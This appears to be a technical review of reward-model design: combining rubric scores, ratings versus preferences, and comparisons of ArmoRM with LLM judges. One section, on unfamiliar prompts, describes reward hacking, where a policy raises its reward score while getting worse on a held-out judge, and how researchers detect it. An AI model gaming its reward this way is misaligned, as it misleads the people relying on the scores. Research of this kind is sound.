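With equal weights, an objective whose scores vary widely affects the ranking more than one whose scores barely change. Suppose a judge gives graded scores on three equally weighted criteria. It gives 0 for an unmet criterion, 12 for meeting the first, and 5 for meeting either of the others, because it is more confident about the first. An answer that meets only the first criterion totals 12, while one that meets the other two totals 10, so the first answer ranks higher despite meeting fewer criteria.

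*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. The paper shows that the difference between two answers' totals is the sum of three parts: the difference if every criterion had the average gain, the effect of unequal gains, and the judge's remaining errors. In the example, after dividing by the number of criteria, equal gains would put the first answer ahead by 2.44. Unequal gains lower that by 3.11, so the first answer ends up behind by 0.67.

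One test of this problem used Mistral-7B as the judge, on data with a known verdict for every criterion. The judge's totals ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the one that met fewer.

The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, even though they used the correct verdicts to do the rescaling. The share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A criterion with a small gain is often one the judge can't assess well, and dividing its scores by a small number enlarges the errors along with the signal.

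They instead limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, the method sorts all the scores, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. Any score below the low median or above the high one moves to that median. In the example, the medians are 0 and 5, so the 12 becomes 5 and the answer that meets two criteria wins by 10 to 5. Limiting scores this way raised the share of perfectly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Switching to a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.9% without limiting any scores, so the quality of the scores mattered more than the method of combining them.

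Clipping had a larger effect in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before this training, 45.8 after training on the raw totals, and 52.2 after training on the clipped totals.

Fitting weights to labels is another way to deal with unequal gains, because the fitted weights adjust for the size of the scores as well as their importance. Compared with equal weights, the weights supplied with the test data lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups in four of ten comparisons, while weights learned from labelled data raised it in nine of ten. However, the correct order in these tests depends on how many criteria each answer meets, not on which answer people prefer.

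### Credit without its precondition, and credit twice

Some criteria should count only if another one holds. Citing evidence deserves little credit if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum counts each criterion whether or not the one it depends on holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting errors false credit, a term that also covers undeserved penalties.

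Their method, GEAR, starts with a graph that links each criterion to those it depends on. A language model builds the graph once for each rubric. The judge then gives every criterion a score p between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as a probability. If criterion i depends on criterion j, the adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

where λ is the share of credit that remains if the precondition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that doesn't apply at all without its precondition. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for citing evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. GEAR then adds up the adjusted scores with the usual weights.

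Lv and colleagues trained two language models with each reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the plain sum and 72.6 with GEAR. A version that removed all credit whenever a precondition failed scored 64.0, below the plain sum, probably because a single error by the judge could remove valid credit. Linking criteria at random didn't help either, which suggests that the gain came from the actual dependencies. Human annotators compared 250 pairs of answers blind and preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties.

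Much of the improvement doesn't require a graph. Writing the precondition into the criterion ("cites evidence, and the facts are correct") and keeping the plain sum raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. If the rubric is short, rewriting a few criteria is much easier than building a graph.

GEAR doesn't address double counting. If a rubric has one criterion for recommending a doctor's visit and another for advising medical follow-up, one sentence can earn points for both. The graph reduces credit only when a precondition fails, and here both criteria are met. The simplest remedy is to merge such criteria or split one weight between them, which would also work for ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads.

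### Fixed points ignore how hard a criterion is

A criterion that gets the same verdict for every answer in a group adds the same points to every total, so it cannot affect the ranking. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria were like this, depending on the dataset and model. The other criteria may not be equally informative. A sum of points also produces ties between answers that meet different criteria.

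Their solution comes from educational testing. Item response theory treats each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. If an answer's overall quality is z, the chance that it meets the criterion is

P = F(a(z − b))

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method looks for the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. That value is the reward.

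Suppose two criteria are worth equal points and each has a discrimination of 1, but their difficulties are 0 and 2. A weighted sum gives the same score to an answer that meets only the easier criterion and one that meets only the harder criterion. If F is the cumulative normal curve, as in the method of Yazdani and colleagues, the estimated quality is about 0.4 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second, so the second ranks higher. If F is a logistic curve, difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, and the method becomes a weighted sum that uses each criterion's discrimination as its weight.

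A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and it updates on new verdicts during training. Qwen3.5-4B trained this way met 75.1% of criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% for the points-based reward. With two other language models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, so there is little evidence yet of a general improvement in quality.

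The method saves computation because it can estimate which criteria would be most informative about the current answers and have the judge check only those. A model trained with half the criteria checked this way scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the full points-based reward. Checking a random half with the points-based reward lowered the score by 2.3 points.

However, a criterion's discrimination measures how closely it tracks the quality indicated by the other criteria, not how important it is. The network learns discrimination from the judge's verdicts rather than from anyone's preferences. The theory also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. This assumption fails when objectives conflict, as when one criterion rewards detail and another rewards brevity.

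### What the weighted sum has in its favour

A weighted sum needs only its weights, which a few dozen target labels may be enough to set. The alternatives need more information. Grouping requires someone to decide which criteria belong together, GEAR needs a graph, and item response theory needs many verdicts.

A weighted sum also limits the effect of random errors. If four objectives have equal weights and one score is wrong by 0.2, the total is wrong by only 0.05, whereas the lowest score could be wrong by the full 0.2. Yazdani and colleagues found a similar advantage when they added errors to the judge's verdicts. When the errors affected all criteria equally, counting the criteria met was slightly more reliable than their method, which did better when the errors were concentrated in a few criteria.

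A weighted sum is sometimes the right rule. On ResearchQA, a test where the goal is broad coverage, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports 62.9 for the model trained on a weighted sum and 61.1 for the one trained on rewritten groups. On writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points instead of lowering it.

The worst results above come from training, where a language model has thousands of steps to learn what the reward scores too highly. The model has no chance to learn this when the sum only ranks existing answers. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the plain sum ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly with the weaker judge and 96.9% with the stronger one, and clipping added less than a percentage point in either case.

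A known failure can often be fixed without giving up the weighted sum. In the heart attack example, an extra penalty of more than 2 points for leaving out the ambulance puts the right answer first. Logistic regression can fit this penalty along with the other weights if enough of the labelled pairs include that mistake. If only two of forty pairs include it, setting the penalty by hand is safer.

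## Is it better to learn from several ratings or from one preference?

Converting ratings into preference pairs discards both the size of the gap between two answers and how good each answer was. Two poor answers graded 1 and 2 produce the same label as two good ones graded 4 and 5. The label also doesn't show which quality made one answer preferable.

Ratings lose something as well. Two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though most readers would pick the same one.

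### The same answers, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Annotators graded each HelpSteer2 answer on the five objectives, then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The preferences mostly followed the grades, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. But when two answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

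The team then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the different labels and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five objectives | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs converted from ratings | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

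"With strength" means the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the preferred answer was. If the model scores that answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one. This raised the result from 91.5 to 92.7, so the strength of each preference seems worth recording in either format. But subtracting the strength from the score gap, as an earlier method does, gave 91.5 again, so the benefit depends on how the loss uses it.

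The model trained on helpfulness ratings and the one trained on preferences with strength scored 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, a difference of about nine of its 2,985 prompts if every prompt counted equally. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, so a difference this small means little.

More surprisingly, five ratings did no better than one, even though the five-objective model had an advantage. The weights used to combine its objectives came from a search on RewardBench itself.

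Training on ratings and then on new preferences gave the best result in the table, but preference pairs converted from the existing ratings added nothing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a language model directly on the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the new preferences raised the trained model's win rate from 38.1% to 40.4%, while the converted pairs lowered it to 32.6%.

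Ratings have one practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A model trained on them gives scores that mostly stay on the annotators' scale, so a helpfulness score of 3 out of 4 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. The best preference-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A ratings-trained model would be much easier to use for discarding every answer below a certain standard.

### What objective ratings cost

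A HelpSteer2 annotator gives ten grades per prompt, five for each answer, whereas giving a preference takes one choice. Three annotators, the minimum, therefore make 30 judgements instead of three. The dataset has only about 20,000 rated answers, but *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the few sources of high-quality human ratings on several objectives.

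Preferences are also noisy. Agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators on preferences was only 0.49 before filtering, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the team removed outlying annotations, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs without a clear winner, which left 7,118 pairs from roughly 10,000 prompts.

Language models can rate answers far more cheaply, as GPT-4 did for the roughly 240,000 answers in UltraFeedback, but their ratings are not always reliable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench and favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

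However, human ratings do not always give better results than GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on ratings alone. It scored 55.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human ratings and 50.6 with UltraFeedback's 240,000 GPT-4 ratings, which they cite as evidence for human labels. But the larger Mistral 7B scored 66.0 with the human ratings and 76.3 with GPT-4's. The number of ratings may matter more for some models, and the Gemma scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

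### Training both kinds of head together

Since preference pairs are easier to get than ratings on several objectives, Zhang and colleagues use the pairs to improve the objective scores. Their method, SMORM (July 2025), puts a preference head and a set of objective heads on one language model and trains everything together. The loss is

L = average over pairs of [−log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))] + average over rated answers of [(r₁ − g₁)² + … + (rₖ − gₖ)²]

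Here s is the preference head's score, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The rᵢ are the objective heads' scores, and the gᵢ are the annotators' grades. The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the squared error used for ratings. The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets.

ArmoRM's backbone stayed frozen while its heads were trained. SMORM trains the backbone too, so the preference pairs and the ratings can both change the representation that the preference head and the objective heads share. After training, a single pass through the model gives all the scores. The user can take the preference score, the average of the objective scores, or the average of the two.

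The theoretical link between the two losses is that accurate scores lead to accurate preferences. If the scores have a mean squared error of E, the predicted probability that people prefer one answer is off by at most

¼ × √(2E)

on average, provided the errors on the two answers are uncorrelated. The ¼ is the steepest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. With E at 0.04, the probability would be off by at most 0.07.

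Zhang and colleagues then argue that joint training lowers E for both kinds of head. Ratings and pairs both carry information about the shared representation, so using both makes it depend less on chance features of either dataset. They assume that grades on each objective tend to rise with overall preference. Their argument applies to very large samples, so it can't be used to predict how much a model with billions of parameters will gain from 20,000 ratings.

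They also prove a lower limit on the average objective score:

(r₁ + … + rₖ)/k ≥ c × s − ε

The number c depends on how strongly the grades rise with the preference score, and ε allows for everything else. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. An answer with a preference score of 2 then has an average objective score of at least 0.8, and one with a preference score of 1 has at least 0.3. The second answer's average could still be 0.9, which may put it ahead of the first, so the limit doesn't guarantee that the heads agree on a ranking. The proof also takes the representation as given, so the limit would hold for heads on a frozen backbone too. The support for training them together therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

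### What each head gains

The main experiments used preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues combined either 400,000 of these pairs with UltraFeedback's ratings or 40,000 with HelpSteer2's. The table gives RewardBench scores, with a plain average of the objective scores in the last two columns.

| Base model and number of pairs | Pairs only | SMORM, preference head | Ratings only | SMORM, objective heads |
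|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Both kinds of head improved in every case. Some of the improvement may come from more data, since the joint model was trained on two datasets and each model it was compared with was trained on one. A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B removed that advantage by making the preference pairs from the same ratings. The objective heads still improved, from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. These gains are encouraging, but both models started near chance. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, pairs made from ratings had added nothing to the 70-billion-parameter model, perhaps because it had already learned what it could from the ratings.

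The objective heads were weak before joint training. RM-Bench, a newer test of reward models, pairs a correct answer with one that contains a small error, and in its normal setting both have the same style. A model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings gave the two answers the same correctness score on average. After joint training with 40,000 preference pairs, the correct answer scored 0.43 higher in normalized units. The two answers should also be rated about equally verbose, and the variance of the difference in verbosity scores fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

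Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their 7-billion-parameter model beat one ten times as large, 89.0 to 88.8. The smaller model used a gating network trained on the 40,000 preference pairs. The same setup scored 79.9 with a plain average of the objective scores, so the gate apparently added about nine points. The ratings-only model had no similar gate, so it is hard to tell how much of the 89.0 is due to joint training.

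The comparison with ArmoRM is better evidence that the method needs fewer labels. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on 20,000 ratings and 80,000 pairs matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on the four main sections of RewardBench. ArmoRM used about 16 times as many examples in total, although it started from an older Llama model.

### Unfamiliar prompts and reward exploitation

To test SMORM on data unlike its training set, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings. The preference head scored 76.0% on new Unified-Feedback pairs, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary reward model. Joint training also helped on two unfamiliar tests. The gain was much larger on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (83.2% compared with 73.4%), but smaller on MT-Bench (73.4% compared with 71.2%).

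A harder test is to optimize against the reward model. A language model trained on its scores can learn to write answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B against each reward model. In a separate test, they had it write up to 405 answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. They used a third reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as a substitute for human judgement. Reward hacking is occurring when scores rise on the reward model being optimized against but fall on the third model.

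The main comparison used prompts from a different source than the reward model's preference pairs. With Gemma 2B as the reward model, SMORM's stand-in scores rose in both tests and were the highest of all the methods. GRM, a rival method that adds a text-generation task to reward training, did well in the training test, but in the other test its stand-in score fell as the number of answers increased. Averaging separately trained preference and ratings models also worked in the training test, but did worse than an ordinary reward model in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak objective scores.

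The benefit is less clear for larger reward models. With Mistral 7B, even the ordinary reward model showed no obvious hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still did better.

GPT-4o also compared the trained language models on 500 Unified-Feedback prompts. In the version with 40,000 pairs, it preferred the model trained with SMORM's preference head on 75.7% of prompts and the model trained with an ordinary reward model on 23.8%. These prompts came from the same source as the pairs, so the result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar prompts. Training also left out the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Leaving it out makes reward hacking easier and may have widened the gap.

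Training a model against the ordinary reward model raised its answers' scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered their scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training a second model against SMORM raised all five. This result is only suggestive, because the scores came from SMORM's own objective heads, which share a representation with the head used to train the second model.

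### Do the findings agree?

Both teams found that ratings and preferences work better together than alone. The order of training can matter if one head learns from both. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on preferences first and helpfulness ratings second, the model scored 92.2, below the 93.0 for ratings alone. They suspect that preference training had left the model's outputs too far from the 0-to-4 rating scale. SMORM avoids this problem by giving each kind of label its own head.

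It is less clear that each answer needs several ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, training on the helpfulness rating alone worked slightly better than training on all five ratings. Zhang and colleagues credit their gains to the variety of objectives, but they don't compare SMORM with a joint model that has only a helpfulness head. Such a model might achieve much of the improvement with a fifth of the ratings.

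*HelpSteer3-Preference* illustrates the trouble with combining several criteria in one label, though it doesn't settle the question because it has no separate test of ratings. Its dataset contains 40,476 human preferences, and annotators of the programming answers considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on these preferences alone and tested it on RM-Bench. The model picked the right answer 94.0% of the time when that answer was also longer or better formatted, but only 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer was. A developer with separate ratings for correctness and style could try to fix this by changing their weights, while a developer with one preference per pair would probably need new labels.

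### Two different shortages

SMORM helps when there are too few objective ratings to build a good model, but it still needs thousands of them, along with tens of thousands of preference pairs. A person with forty target labels has too few for SMORM and would normally start from a model that someone else has already trained.

More target labels would not make up for bad heads. If the correctness head gives right and wrong answers the same score, no weight on correctness will separate them. Even with better heads, it would still be necessary to find out which weights suit the person.

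Joint training could make adaptation harder. It pulls each head's score towards overall preference, and if the heads become too similar, changing the weights on them will hardly change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the combined scores predict preferences, but not how well each head still tracks its own quality. Anyone planning to refit the weights should first check this on a few rated answers.

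When collecting the target labels, it seems worth asking people how much better the preferred answer is. This takes little extra effort, and logistic regression can give strong preferences more weight. The evidence that this helps comes from thousands of pairs, though, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would help with forty.

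## How do the two compare before either is adapted to the task?

In 2024, the multi-objective reward model ArmoRM beat GPT-4 as a judge on RewardBench. On harder tests, the best LLM judges have done better than ArmoRM, with most of their lead coming from mathematics, code and factual knowledge. An evaluator that is good at picking the better response doesn't necessarily produce output that works well for training a language model.

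### ArmoRM's lead in 2024

Wang, Xiong and colleagues published these RewardBench scores with ArmoRM:

| | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 model, 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 70B | 86.3 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
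| Bradley–Terry model, 8B | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.3 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 72.6 |

The prior sets, which are older preference tests, count half as much as each main section. ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of a model more than forty times its size and beat GPT-4 Turbo by 4.8 points. About half of its lead over GPT-4 Turbo came from the reasoning section.

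ArmoRM also scored 5.4 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit their design for this, but the heads and gate also learned from a great deal of extra data, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the design and how much from the extra training.

Most of the lead depends on the gate. The fixed-weight version scored 84.9, only 1.3 points above the Bradley–Terry model and 0.7 above GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who replaces the gate with a single set of refitted weights therefore starts from a model roughly level with GPT-4 Turbo.

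ArmoRM may also have had an advantage over the judges because its training resembled part of the test. RewardBench reuses material from earlier datasets listed in *JudgeBench*, including a collection of step-by-step mathematics solutions, and ArmoRM's gate was trained on similar solutions. This could have helped on the reasoning section even if none of the test answers appeared in the training data. The GPT-4 judges were only prompted, and language models have improved a great deal since.

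### Pairs that are harder to tell apart

Frick, Li and colleagues built a harder test, PPE, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Part of it uses questions whose answers a program can check. They had a language model answer each question 32 times, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the evaluator can't rely on differences in style between models. The mistakes are also the model's own, whereas some benchmarks insert errors deliberately.

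The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator picked the correct answer. Claude 3.5 appears twice because Frick and colleagues tried it with two prompts.

| | Knowledge | Maths | Science | Code | Following instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| ArmoRM | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5, Alpaca prompt | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 59 |

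With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the two candidates. This seems to help most when the judge can feasibly work out the answer. On code and instruction following, Claude 3.5 did no better than ArmoRM, and neither scored far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Changing the prompt changed Claude 3.5's score by nine points, almost twice ArmoRM's lead over GPT-4 Turbo on RewardBench. A judge's benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the language model, and a different prompt could change whether the judge scores above or below ArmoRM. The best score on PPE was 69, by Athene-RM-70B, a reward model that doesn't write verdicts.

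JudgeBench is harder still. Its 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing on them. The pairs may be unusually difficult for GPT-4o, though, because it wrote the answers itself, to questions it got right only some of the time.

JudgeBench also runs every judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and counts contradictory verdicts as errors. A judge that picked at random each time would be right both times on 25% of pairs. A reward model's scores don't depend on the order, so random scores would be right on 50%. A judge can therefore score low because its verdict changes when the answers are swapped, which cannot happen with a reward model.

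### ArmoRM beside newer judges

RightDiff (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both still use ArmoRM as a point of comparison. The second paper introduces STEP-GRM, a judge that writes a rubric and gives a verdict on each criterion before choosing a winner. The papers share a first author and give identical scores for the older models, so they count as one set of evidence about those models.

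| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward models** | | | | | | |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 |
| SteerLM-RM, 70B | 88.8 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 49.3 | 51.2 |
| **Prompted judges** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
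| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.0 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 47.5 | 83.0 |
| **Trained judges** | | | | | | |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | 87.2 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 93.9 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |

The ranking depends on the benchmark. None of the ten trained judges in the STEP-GRM comparison beats ArmoRM on RewardBench, but nine of them beat it on RM-Bench, where the errors to detect are small. Both papers average the two benchmarks, which hides this difference and puts ArmoRM at 79.1 and GPT-4o at 79.6.

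GPT-4o's lead over ArmoRM on RM-Bench comes entirely from mathematics and code, where it is about ten points ahead. ArmoRM scored 57.5 on mathematics and 53.1 on code, surprisingly low for a model that scored 97.3 on RewardBench's reasoning section. Its training data may have included problems like RewardBench's, or the right answers there may have been easier to recognize by their style. Either way, the RewardBench score is a poor guide to whether ArmoRM can find a mistake in unfamiliar mathematics.

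Prompted judges do not consistently outperform multi-objective reward models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than ArmoRM on RM-Bench, although Claude 3.5 beat ArmoRM on PPE with the right prompt. Results for multi-objective models vary at least as much. SteerLM-RM scored close to chance on RM-Bench. It appears to be the 70B HelpSteer2 model from the 2024 table, since their section scores are nearly identical.

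The trained judges RightDiff and STEP-GRM also use a newer base model, Qwen3-8B, than ArmoRM, which uses Llama-3 8B. Their training pairs include collections for mathematics and code. A multi-objective model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same data might close much of the gap, but neither table includes one.

### Which scores are comparable

Scores in the same column of a table are comparable, with the reservation about prompts, but scores from different tables usually aren't. ArmoRM's RewardBench score rises from 89.0 to 90.4 because the later figure is a plain average of the four main sections and leaves out the prior sets, which had pulled the first figure down. It rises even though the later table lists a slightly lower safety score for ArmoRM, 90.5 instead of 92.2. GPT-4o's score rises from 83.3 to 86.7 for the same reason and because the later table lists a specific version, from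 August 2024.

PPE and RewardBench differ so much in difficulty that only the ranking of evaluators within each test is meaningful. Even that ranking may not apply to new tasks that these tables don't cover, such as marking biology answers or judging emails by one person's taste.

The target labels are a more relevant test, and running both evaluators on them before adapting either takes little effort. But forty pairs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. An evaluator that gets 28 of 40 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to 82%. That is precise enough to reject an evaluator that does very badly on the task, but not to detect the kind of five-point difference that separates models on benchmarks.

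### Good rankings can make poor rewards

So far the evaluators have only had to pick the better of two answers. Frick and colleagues also used several reward models to train language models, then had people vote on the resulting models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a single-score reward model and a generative judge on the same 40,500 human preferences, starting from the same language model. The judge ranked answers clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it had the advantage of also learning from the annotators' written reasons, which a single-score model can't use directly.

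Many training methods need a number for each answer. Researchers often have the judge compare the new answer with a reference answer, and use the probability it gives to the verdict "the new answer is better" as the reward. But this probability measures the judge's confidence. After writing out its reasons, a judge tends to give its verdict a probability close to 1, so an answer that is slightly better than the reference and one that is much better may both get 0.99.

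This is a particular problem for GRPO, the training method in these experiments. GRPO has the language model write a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer gets a reward of about 0.99, this magnifies tiny differences that may be noise.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead count how many comparisons each answer wins. In one version, the judge compares each answer with eight fixed answers, called anchors, and each win adds 0.1 to the reward. An answer that beats six anchors gets 0.6, however confident the judge was in each comparison. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with each reward. The model's win rate was 27.4 before this training.

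| Source of the reward | 3B evaluator | 8B evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Judge's probability | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Judge's wins against eight anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 37.5 | 41.3 |

With the smaller evaluators, using the judge's probability raised the win rate by only 0.9 points over the single-score model. With the larger ones, it raised the win rate by 2.6 points but gave worse results than the single-score model on three of the other four tests. Removing the written reasons, as an earlier model called GRAM does, made little difference overall. Counting wins helped on all five tests with both sizes of evaluator.

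This supports the idea that the judge's rankings contained useful information that was missing from its probabilities. But the main comparison doesn't convert the single-score model's rankings into wins in the same way, so part of the improvement could come from counting wins, and a reward model could gain that part too. The single-score model also isn't a multi-objective one. ArmoRM would avoid overconfident verdicts because it scores each answer separately, but this experiment doesn't show how well a language model would learn from those scores.

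### Reasoning before the verdict

Things can go wrong even when verdicts aren't converted to scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a training method that needs no scores. A language model repeatedly writes two stories for the same prompt, the judge picks one, and the model learns to favour stories like the one picked.

The experiment compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that output only a verdict. Both kinds learned from the labels of a much larger judge, which had been trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs of stories. This larger judge also rated the stories that the language models wrote after training.

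Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. Yet training with answer-only judges produced the higher-rated language model in seven of eight matched settings. With each model taken at its best point, the gap averaged 126 rating points, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated model would win about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the gap was too large to be explained by chance variation in the recorded comparisons.

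A more accurate judge did not always produce a better language model, even between versions of the same judge. One version of a reasoning judge agreed with the large judge on 79.2% of pairs and a later version on 82.3%, but the earlier one produced the better language model. Larger judges were generally more useful, including some larger than the language model they were training.

It is too early to conclude that reasoning harms a judge, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as output. The large judge that rated the results is also an answer-only model, so it may share the preferences of the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare a sample of the stories, it preferred those from answer-only training in just over half of the pairs (42 of 80). A high rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting with an answer-only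 judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

In the same study, a 4-billion-parameter judge given only a prompt agreed with the large judge on 60.0% of pairs, compared with 83.2% after training on about 21,000 labelled pairs. A small prompted judge may therefore be a weak starting point for judging matters of taste, although these labels reflect the preferences of Reddit users and of one model that imitates them.

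### A small probe against a larger judge

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a design that falls between the two kinds of evaluator. A language model reads the question, the answer and one criterion from a rubric, but generates no text. A small classifier, called a probe, uses the model's internal activations at the last token to predict the probability that the answer meets the criterion. A weighted sum then combines the probabilities.

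The probe works much like one of ArmoRM's heads, except that the criterion is part of the text, so the same probe can score any written criterion, whereas ArmoRM would need a new head for each one.

On science questions, Xie and colleagues compared the probe's decisions with GPT-4o's. They used macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria so that an evaluator can't score well by accepting everything. A perfect score is 1. With Qwen3-1.7B as the language model, the probe scored 0.835, while the same model's written yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.443. Even the larger Qwen3-8B's written verdicts scored only 0.609.

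The small model's written verdicts usually erred by being too generous. For example, one answer said that stars release energy by turning hydrogen into helium, but it didn't explain that fusion converts mass into energy, which the criterion also required. The written verdict accepted the answer, while the probe and GPT-4o rejected it.

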